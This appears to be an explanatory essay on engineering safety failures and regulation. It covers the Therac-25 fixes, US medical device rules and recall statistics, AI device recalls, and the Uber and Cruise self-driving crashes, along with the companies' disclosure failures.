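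Better software might have done the interlocks' job. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compares simplified mathematical models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25. In the Therac-20 model, the interlocks block the command to fire until the flattener is in place. Making the Therac-25's software block the same command removed the race condition from its model, without the expense of new hardware. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) reports that the modeled Therac-25 stays safe if the operator presses Enter repeatedly, but not if the operator selects the mode again.

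Such methods can find a race condition before it hurts anyone, but they cover only what the model includes. A software block on the real machine would have depended on the program checking the turntable's position, and at Yakima the program skipped that check.

### The plan and its five revisions

In May 1986, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL submitted its first version in June, with six items. Most were changes to software or manuals, but one was a new circuit that would, independently of the software, shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

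The FDA asked how AECL would test the changes. AECL answered in September that no single test plan existed for the software, but said its proposals improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The first revision of the proposals, in November, added a test plan and 12 more software changes. AECL still wanted operators to be able to press P after some dose faults, and gave this up only in the second revision, in December.

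Hospitals kept treating patients during these exchanges. Gordon Symonds, the Canadian official whose report led to the regulator's 1985 requests, told Rose that a ban would have meant telling patients they could not have their treatment. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the Yakima overdose of January 1987. No hospital had received them by then, nine months after Tyler.

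The FDA and its Canadian counterpart then had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use, and this advice remained in effect until August. The FDA now also required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

Hospital physicists had also been pressing for hardware safeguards. For more than a year, most had not known about accidents elsewhere. U.S. law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA, but did not require hospitals to do so until Congress changed it in 1990. At the first meeting of a user group they formed, in the summer of 1986, the physicists complained that AECL gave them incomplete information, and the company replied that it did not want to spread rumors. A Vancouver clinic had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, and a Toronto hospital had fitted its machine with a monitor that measured each pulse of radiation before treating any patients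 with it.

At the second meeting, in March 1987, the users, AECL and the regulators took one day to review all six accidents together and agree on what to do. According to Rose, the physicists decided that the machine needed a hardware fix whatever AECL did to the software. They also asked to see the source code, but AECL refused. When they asked for an independent evaluation of the software, AECL said it might not be possible.

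Three more revisions followed between March and July. In June, an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's own test data seemed to prove that the Tyler patch did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. The final plan included:

- a circuit, separate from the software, that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse
- a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position
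- interlocks that kept the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong place
- a full stop after any dose fault, so that operators had to enter the prescription again
- error messages in plain words
- patches for both known faults, and 23 other software changes

The fifth and last revision also drew on a new safety analysis. A draft of the analysis that AECL sent the FDA in June had identified four potentially hazardous parts of the machine that the fourth revision did not cover. As part of the analysis, an outside consultant read the code that spread the beam and selected its energy. The consultant found no errors but could not be confident that the code was reliable, and AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

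Judd tested the new safeguards in Yakima with an AECL representative. He aimed the beam at a block of plastic, disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, restored the up-arrow key and reloaded the old software. The pulse monitor still shut the machine down. By 1994, Rose reports, hospitals had used the repaired machines for about seven years without an accident. Six overdoses had occurred in the first four years or so of use, and at that rate about ten more would have followed. The accident record alone cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the patches, but Judd's test does so by showing that the beam still stopped with the patches removed.

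### Leveson's lessons

In *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to *Safeware*, Leveson argues that AECL confused reliability with safety. The company concluded that the software was safe because it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. But the same code was harmless in the Therac-20 and lethal in the Therac-25, so safety must be a property of the whole machine. Complex software will always contain another bug, so engineers should make sure that no single software error can cause a catastrophe, as they already do for hardware.

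Leveson returned to the case in *The Therac-25* (2017) and found that little had changed. Engineers still replaced hardware protection with software and trusted old code in new machines. Companies still investigated accidents superficially and blamed operators, which led to "patching symptoms". Leveson also objected to developing software that can kill with methods that suit websites, such as writing the requirements after the design.

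The Therac-25 was unusual in that its faults were coding errors. According to Leveson, almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. Testing the code against its specification cannot reveal such a mistake.

Leveson criticizes numerical estimates of risk most strongly. In 30 years of reading accident reports and taking part in investigations, Leveson had found that in every case involving software, someone had used such an estimate to argue that the accident could not happen. These cases include only systems that failed, though. Safe systems may have had similar estimates, so the pattern does not show how often the estimates mislead. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety program, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities.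 The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the program began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that the program covered. Chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, but we can't tell from the record how much the ban on probabilities contributed.

Leveson writes that the FDA's response was impressive once it understood the Therac-25 accidents, but that its later follow-through was weak. She says the agency still puts more effort into collecting reports of harm from machines like this one than into preventing that harm.

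## Did the medical device rules that followed prevent harm?

The US rules that followed the Therac-25 accidents probably prevented some harm, but nobody has measured how much. Congress required hospitals to report deaths, and the FDA required manufacturers to plan, test and document their designs. Software recalls then became more common, which may partly reflect more software and better detection rather than a failure of the rules.

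### Where the rules came from

The Therac-25 was only one reason Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act in November 1990. Congress also had evidence that the FDA rarely heard about dangerous devices. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Congress had also held hearings on the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which killed far more people than the Therac-25 did when its metal struts snapped.

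The Act also let the FDA regulate how manufacturers design devices, and the agency justified its new design rules with recall statistics. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) attributes to design about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from 1983 to 1989, in products ranging from chair lifts to pacemakers. It attributes over 90% of software failures to design, and the usual mistake was failing to validate the program before production. The Therac-25 accidents probably drew attention to software, but the FDA could make a case for design rules from the recall figures alone.

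### What hospitals had to report

Under the 1990 Act, a hospital that learned that a device might have contributed to a death had 10 working days to tell the FDA and the manufacturer. It had to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it did not know who the manufacturer was. Twice a year, it also had to send the FDA a summary of all its reports.

Had the rules been in force during the Therac-25 accidents, the hospital's summary to the FDA might have mattered most. The hospital in Marietta would have reported its patient's injury to AECL, which already knew of the complaint. But its summary would have reached the FDA around January 1986, two months before the first overdose at Tyler, though someone at the agency would still have had to notice it.

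GAO concluded that the reporting system did not provide the early warning Congress had wanted. Manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in 1991–1994 as in the previous four years, though GAO could not tell how much of the increase came from the Act. The FDA dealt with deaths and serious injuries first and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years. Many malfunctions are near misses, so these were the reports most likely to warn the agency before anyone died.

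Hospitals and manufacturers also failed to file many reports. GAO compared their death reports for 1992–1995 and found about 5,000 deaths that manufacturers had reported and hospitals had not. It partly blamed the FDA, which did not issue its final reporting regulation until December 1995. Earlier, GAO (1989) had found that only about a quarter of the companies the FDA expected to report did so in any given year.

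Under-reporting continued long after the Act. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that found 142 malware infections of medical devices between 2009 and 2011. None of them appeared in the FDA's database of adverse events.

### What manufacturers had to do

The 1996 regulation introduced design controls, which are legally required steps for specifying, reviewing, testing and documenting a product's design before release. A manufacturer must:

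- write down what the device has to do, based on what its users need
- hold formal reviews that include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review
- verify that the finished design meets the written requirements
- validate that the device meets users' needs in real or simulated use
- check and approve every later change to the design, and keep a record of it all

Validation is meant to catch the flawed requirements that Leveson blamed for most software accidents.

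The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains how to apply these rules to software. It reports that software caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998. In 192 of them (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. Manufacturers therefore cannot assume that a patch is safer than the original product, though the figures do not show that most patches do harm, because the FDA did not count the changes that went well. The guidance asks manufacturers to validate a change and work out how it affects the rest of the program.

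ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management, requires a manufacturer to identify foreseeable hazards, estimate the risk from each and control it. The manufacturer should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures such as interlocks, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. AECL reversed this order when it told hospitals to tape over the up-arrow key instead of first fixing the design.

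IEC 62304, published in 2006, covers the software's whole life, including maintenance after release. It sorts software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could cause: no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. The higher the class, the more design work and testing the manufacturer has to document. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, so AECL's estimate of one in 100 billion would not have lowered the class. A manufacturer can move to a lower class by adding protection outside the software, which gives it a reason to keep hardware interlocks. The standard is voluntary in the United States, but many companies use it to show the FDA that they developed their software properly.

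In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality regulation with ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the standard's requirements as "substantially similar" to the old ones, so design controls remain in force under different wording.

### What the FDA predicted

The FDA made a forecast that could be checked later. Its contractor asked a panel of engineers and regulatory specialists to examine 100 design-related recalls, and the panel judged that design controls could have prevented about 73% of them. From this, the FDA estimated that the rule would prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries a year. It estimated the cost to industry at no more than $81.9 million a year, or roughly $2 million per death avoided, ignoring the benefit of fewer injuries. It also expected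 67 fewer recalls a year than the average of 359.

Medical device recalls rose after the rules were introduced. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted about 1,190 recalls in 2011. They searched the FDA's records for computer-related terms, read the matches, and found that computer-related recalls had roughly doubled in five years, from 153 to 319.

### What kinds of software fault led to recalls

*Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001), the earliest large study, covered 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. Of the 342 faults that Wallace and Kuhn could classify, 43% were logic errors and 24% were calculation errors.

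Wallace and Kuhn then asked how much testing would have found the faults. Only 109 reports had enough detail to tell, and in 98% of those, testing every pair of settings would have found the fault. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was zero and its flow was below 2.2 liters a minute.

Testing pairs takes little work. A device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations but only 19,000 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that needs 180.

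This suggests that many manufacturers had skipped affordable tests. But simple faults are easier to describe, so the 109 detailed reports may make the problem look easier than it was. Testing pairs of settings also would not have revealed the Therac-25's known faults, which depended on how fast an operator typed and on a counter reaching zero.

In later software recalls, manufacturers still relied mostly on repair. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 778 software recalls between 2006 and 2011, and manufacturers answered 80% of them with a new version or a patch. In another 17%, they only sent customers a notice or instructions. Of the 42 computer-related recalls in the FDA's most serious class, 14 were due to software and the rest to hardware, batteries and other causes.

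### Why a recall count can mislead

Estimates of software's share of recalls vary widely. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest recent figure, which is based on the root causes in the FDA's database rather than a reading of each description.

| Study | Recalls covered | Share due to software |
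|---|---|---|
| Wallace and Kuhn | 2,792, from 1983 to 1991 | 6% |
| FDA | 3,140, from 1992 to 1998 | 8% |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | 5,294, from 2006 to 2011 | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues | 43,100, of devices cleared as similar to older ones | 9% |

The first three rows suggest a steady rise, but the last suggests that part of it depends on who does the classifying. The totals are not comparable either, because the FDA keeps a separate record for each product that a recall affects. Alemzadeh and colleagues had to reduce 13,413 records to 5,294 recalls.

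Even a perfect count of recalls would not be enough to determine whether devices had become safer. Suppose 5% of 1,000 devices have a dangerous fault and manufacturers find half of the faults, which leads to 25 recalls. Later there are 2,000 devices, 3% have a dangerous fault, and manufacturers find 90% of the faults. Recalls more than double to 54, even though devices are safer and the number of dangerous ones left undetected has fallen from 25 to 6.

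MedTech Intelligence's *Trends in Medical Device Recalls* cites an FDA report that the agency increased its inspections by 46% after 2007, and argues that recalls fell relative to the size of the industry. The extra inspections may have increased recalls even if device quality stayed the same.

Recalls also depend on managers' judgment. A study of device industry managers, reported by Today's Medical Developments (2018), found that some seem to hesitate to recall a device until they fully understand the defect's cause, because this can make the recall cheaper. Related research by Mukherjee and Sinha, described by Medical Xpress (2018), linked a company's size and product range to whether it tends to recall too readily or too reluctantly.

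The best evidence that companies learn from recalls comes from *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* (2011). Thirumalai and Sinha found that companies with more experience of recalls were less likely to have another, and took this as a sign of learning. It may be, but a company could also learn to avoid announcing recalls. They also found that the financial penalties for recalls were not severe. If so, investors give companies little reason to prevent faults, which strengthens the case for regulation.

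A better measure would be the number of people harmed per use of a device, but hospitals under-report harm and nobody counts how often devices are used.

### The overdoses in Panama

The rules did not prevent a radiotherapy accident in 2000 and 2001 at the National Oncology Institute in Panama City. The institute used planning software from the American company Multidata Systems to calculate how long to expose each patient to the beam. Staff shielded healthy tissue with metal blocks and traced their outlines into the program, which accepted at most four blocks.

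In August 2000, the staff wanted to use five blocks. They found they could trace several blocks as a single block with a hole in it. The program accepted this, but if they traced the outlines in a certain way, it calculated a treatment time about twice as long as it should have and gave no warning. The staff did not check the result by hand, and 28 patients received overdoses before the hospital found the error in March 2001. Investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited that spring. Eight of the patients had died by then, and the investigators attributed at least five of the deaths to radiation.

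In Panama, unlike at Tyler, the staff had deliberately used the program in a way its designers had not planned for, and the machine delivered exactly the treatment they had entered. Design controls could have helped if the company had tested how users get around a limit and made the program reject outlines it could not handle. An independent calculation at the hospital would have caught the error whatever the software did. US law did not require that check, or a report from a hospital in Panama.

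The FDA then took Multidata to court over its compliance with the quality rules, and in 2003 the company agreed to an injunction. The rules gave the agency a way to act against the manufacturer, but only after patients had died.

### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids to patients at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. In a fault called key bounce, the software registered one key press as two, which could turn a rate of 10 into 100.

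Manufacturers usually repaired one fault at a time. Baxter had been correcting its Colleague pumps for years. In April 2010, it told the FDA that it would not begin the next round of corrections until 2012, and the FDA ordered it to recall as many as 200,000 pumps.

That same month, the FDA announced an initiative to address the causes before pumps were sold. In draft guidance, it asked manufacturers to test pumps with the people who would use them and to submit a safety case, which it called an assurance case, showing that the pump controls each known hazard. The FDA also offered to examine software code before a company applied for clearance. It finished the guidance in 2014.

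The initiative addressed a real weakness, but its results are hard to judge. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 15 recalls for dangerous computer-related failures between 2006 and 2011, covering 945,300 pumps. The FDA's database includes 23 deaths linked to computer problems in pumps. Most of that period came before the initiative, and no comparable count covers the years after it. Stricter review of new pumps also did not repair those already in hospitals. In 2020, Becton Dickinson recalled about 774,000 of its Alaris pumps for software and other faults, and it did not obtain clearance for an updated version until 2023.

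### Clearance by similarity

Most devices reach the US market through a premarket review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The review usually doesn't require a trial on patients. In 1989, GAO told Congress in *Medical Devices: The Public Health at Risk* that 94% of devices entering the market over the previous decade or so had taken this route, almost all without direct evidence of safety or effectiveness. The older devices they were compared with had often never been tested either.

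Similarity is a poor guide when a single difference matters, as the Therac-25's missing interlocks showed.

Defenders of 510(k) reply that most new devices are modest improvements, and that requiring a full trial for each would delay them, which would also cause deaths. The FDA can ask for test data, including clinical data, and can refuse clearance if a new technology raises new safety questions. The 1990 Act addressed one of GAO's complaints by defining equivalence in law. Design controls also apply to cleared devices.

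AI devices have revived the argument, since nearly all of them take the 510(k) route. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

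In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less certain pattern. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. After they adjusted for other differences, devices with no information about such a study had a 39% higher risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Problems with how people used the devices had a stronger link to recalls.

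Both studies support requiring more clinical evidence, but neither proves that a trial would have prevented the recalls, since companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push companies to launch too early, but companies that sell more units may also find more faults.

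The low totals are not very reassuring either, because Lee and colleagues could not count updates that companies did not label as recalls. Ren and colleagues found recalls for only 2.1% of software-only products, against 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device. Unlabeled updates may explain this gap, since a company can quietly patch a program more easily than a physical device such as a scanner.

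### Approving updates in advance

AI devices also strain the rules in another way, because their makers want to retrain them often. Ordinarily, a manufacturer must ask the FDA for a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the original device, and if the FDA authorizes it, the company can later make the changes it describes without another application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

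1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its maker expects to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan might require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in scans that were not used to develop it, and to do no worse than before on scans from the old scanners. If it finds only 94%, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the program to detect tumors as well, it has to apply again.

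Such a plan keeps the speed of patch-and-iterate but sets the tests before anyone is under pressure to release. It is a sensible response to the FDA's finding that most software recalls in the 1990s came from changes made after release. Its effect on safety is still unknown, because the data in both AI recall studies end in 2024, before the FDA had finished its guidance. A plan also covers only the changes the company foresees. If a device starts to injure patients unexpectedly, the repair will probably fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer and the FDA will have to decide, while the device is still in use, how much testing the repair needs.

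## What did the Uber and Cruise crashes reveal about self-driving companies?

Companies have to go to the FDA before selling a new radiotherapy machine in the United States, but in 2018 they could test self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona without applying to anyone, provided someone sat in the driver's seat. Uber kept 40 such cars in Tempe, and in March of that year one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco. Uber made its worst mistakes in the months before its crash, while Cruise's best-documented mistakes came in the hours and weeks after its own.

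### The last seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software was approaching at 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

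| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Not moving, or traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
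| 2.5 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard but left it to the operator in the driver's seat, training operators to watch for jaywalkers and using motorized dummies for practice.

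### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash would take very hard or abrupt braking. Braking counted as very hard above about three-quarters of the maximum that police later measured for the car on that road. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

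Uber wanted to avoid false alarms, which would make the car brake hard for no reason. The concern had some basis, since other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though hard braking may not have caused those crashes.

The wait still made the crash worse. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began, and it needed about 68 feet to stop at the braking rate the police measured. If it had braked then, it might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but it would have been moving much more slowly. Instead it hit her at 39 mph. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

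Volvo had built the car with an emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But the British research centre Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and found that the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

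### The operator

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The operator looked down again six seconds before impact and back up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

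Uber could have predicted the operator's inattention. Studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators had found that people are poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse as the automation fails less often. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber also filmed its operators, and in 11 months it had caught 18 of them using their phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's.

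Each of Uber's decisions relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. The one-second wait made sense only if the operator was watching the road. A single operator might have been enough if supervisors had checked the recordings. Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking would have mattered less if Uber's software had applied the brakes fully.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no background in safety. The NTSB also cited Arizona's light oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

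The NTSB accepted that software under development will make mistakes, but it objected that Uber had tested such software on public roads without enough safeguards. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The only criminal case was against the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two people, and a camera set off a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and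 braked without a delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Uber reported that removing the one-second wait had not increased false alarms at 25 mph. This suggests Uber could have dropped the wait earlier by testing at lower speeds, although its software had also improved by the time it did so.

The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations that December and asked for replies within 90 days, but it has no power to enforce them:

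- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, should require every company testing self-driving cars to submit a safety self-assessment, and should evaluate what it receives (two recommendations).
- Arizona should make companies apply before testing, with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications (two recommendations).
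- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should urge other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

Uber had already begun the last of these and expected to finish by 2024, but it sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. Submitting a safety self-assessment to NHTSA was still voluntary when the Cruise car crashed in 2023. In 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes, which helps it learn from failures, but the order does not require a review of companies' plans beforehand. Arizona had changed nothing by the time the NTSB reported, 20 months after Herzberg's death, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

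Pennsylvania acted sooner, publishing guidance in July 2018 that officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing there did, and the state asked each for more information before approving its application.

### The second movement in San Francisco

On the night of October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the woman and stopped. It then pulled over at about 7 mph, dragging her underneath.

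The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Leaving the lane is usually sensible after a minor side impact, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash, but it was dangerous with a person under the car. The car stopped after 20 feet because it detected interference with a tire. Otherwise, its programming would have allowed it to drive up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop.

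Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) released the findings in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees ride services. Quinn Emanuel was investigating its own clients, interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Its account of who knew what is fairly reliable because it draws on messages that employees wrote at the time, but its conclusions about their motives need more caution.

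### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. Reporters initially blamed only the Cruise car, and executives focused on correcting them. "We are under siege," one executive wrote. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told a chat channel of 77 employees that the car appeared to have moved after the collision with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where participants discussed the movement, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

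Cruise's leaders decided not to change its public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, and showed them a video that ended at the impact. The head of communications argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

Cruise did intend to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging. Before the first federal briefing, its deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". But Cruise planned to play the video without explaining the movement unless someone asked.

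| Briefing on October 3 | What happened | When the agency received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The video kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | Cruise probably played the full video, with interruptions; nobody mentioned the dragging | October 13 |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | October 19 |
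| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The video played properly; officials noticed the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it | Watched it at the meeting |

Because Cruise relied on the video instead of describing what happened, disclosure depended on one engineer's home internet connection and on officials noticing a movement in one of nine camera views. Some Cruise employees in the briefings had not seen the full video and learned of the movement along with the officials. According to one employee, a colleague who had attended the DMV briefing said afterwards that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask". The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

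Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not say that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and internet problems could not explain the omission. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it to two lawyers who did know, but the omission remained. The second report, a week later, said there was nothing to add. Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM had pressed it to give a complete account.

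Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward government, and did not find that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It reasoned that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA the same day. This is a good argument about the briefings, but it does not explain the written reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

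### The decision to keep driving

On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a "hot fix", or emergency patch. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall record. No Cruise car had previously injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

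The mileage showed that such a collision was rare, but not that the car would behave safely in the next one. By then the engineers knew it might not. Cruise could have removed the danger by parking the cars, with little inconvenience to passengers who could take a taxi or a bus. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 had faced a much harder choice, because shutting off the machines might have left some patients without treatment.

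The consequences followed over the next 14 months:

- **October 16, 2023:** NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.
- **October 24:** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars in California. It cited both the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose the second movement.
- **Late October:** Cruise paused driverless service in every city.
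- **November 2:** Cruise filed a recall of the software in 950 cars. It said the patch would have kept the car still after the October collision.
- **November and December:** Vogt resigned, other senior leaders left, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff.
- **June 2024:** The CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- **September 2024:** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
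- **November 2024:** Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that deferred prosecution.
- **December 2024:** GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, while GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did, because it stopped the company's business in California and ended its plans to expand there. GM said it left because of the cost of growing the service and increasing competition, so the crash was probably not the only cause.

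### How the companies responded to outsiders

Uber halted its tests before any authority told it to, and made most of its changes before the NTSB issued recommendations. NTSB investigators were pointing out problems to Uber during that time, so it did not reform entirely on its own. Cruise kept driving in California for three weeks after its crash, until the DMV stopped it. Within ten days of the suspension, Cruise had paused its service elsewhere, filed the recall and given NHTSA a written account that included the dragging.

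The crashes may partly explain this difference. Uber's car killed someone in a crash that involved no other vehicle. Cruise's leaders could correctly say that a human driver had caused the first collision, and this seems to have distracted them from what their own car did next.

### Software habits or bad management?

One explanation for both cases is that technology companies applied the habits of software development to cars on public roads. Uber removed a person from each car to test more cars. It relied on software it expected to fail, and strengthened its safeguards only after someone had died. Cruise managed the crash as if it were a website outage, with an emergency chat channel and a top-severity alert called "Sev-0". Its leaders treated a dangerous fault as a rare case to patch while the service kept running. GM, which had long experience with safety regulators, had to urge Cruise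 to complete its crash report.

But much of the evidence fits ordinary bad management just as well. Uber had a drug-testing policy and seldom applied it. Cruise let a paralegal decide whether a federal report needed updating, and nobody took charge of the briefings. AECL was an established maker of nuclear equipment, yet it kept a dangerous machine in use and told hospitals it knew of no similar accidents. Waymo grew out of Google and has reported far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

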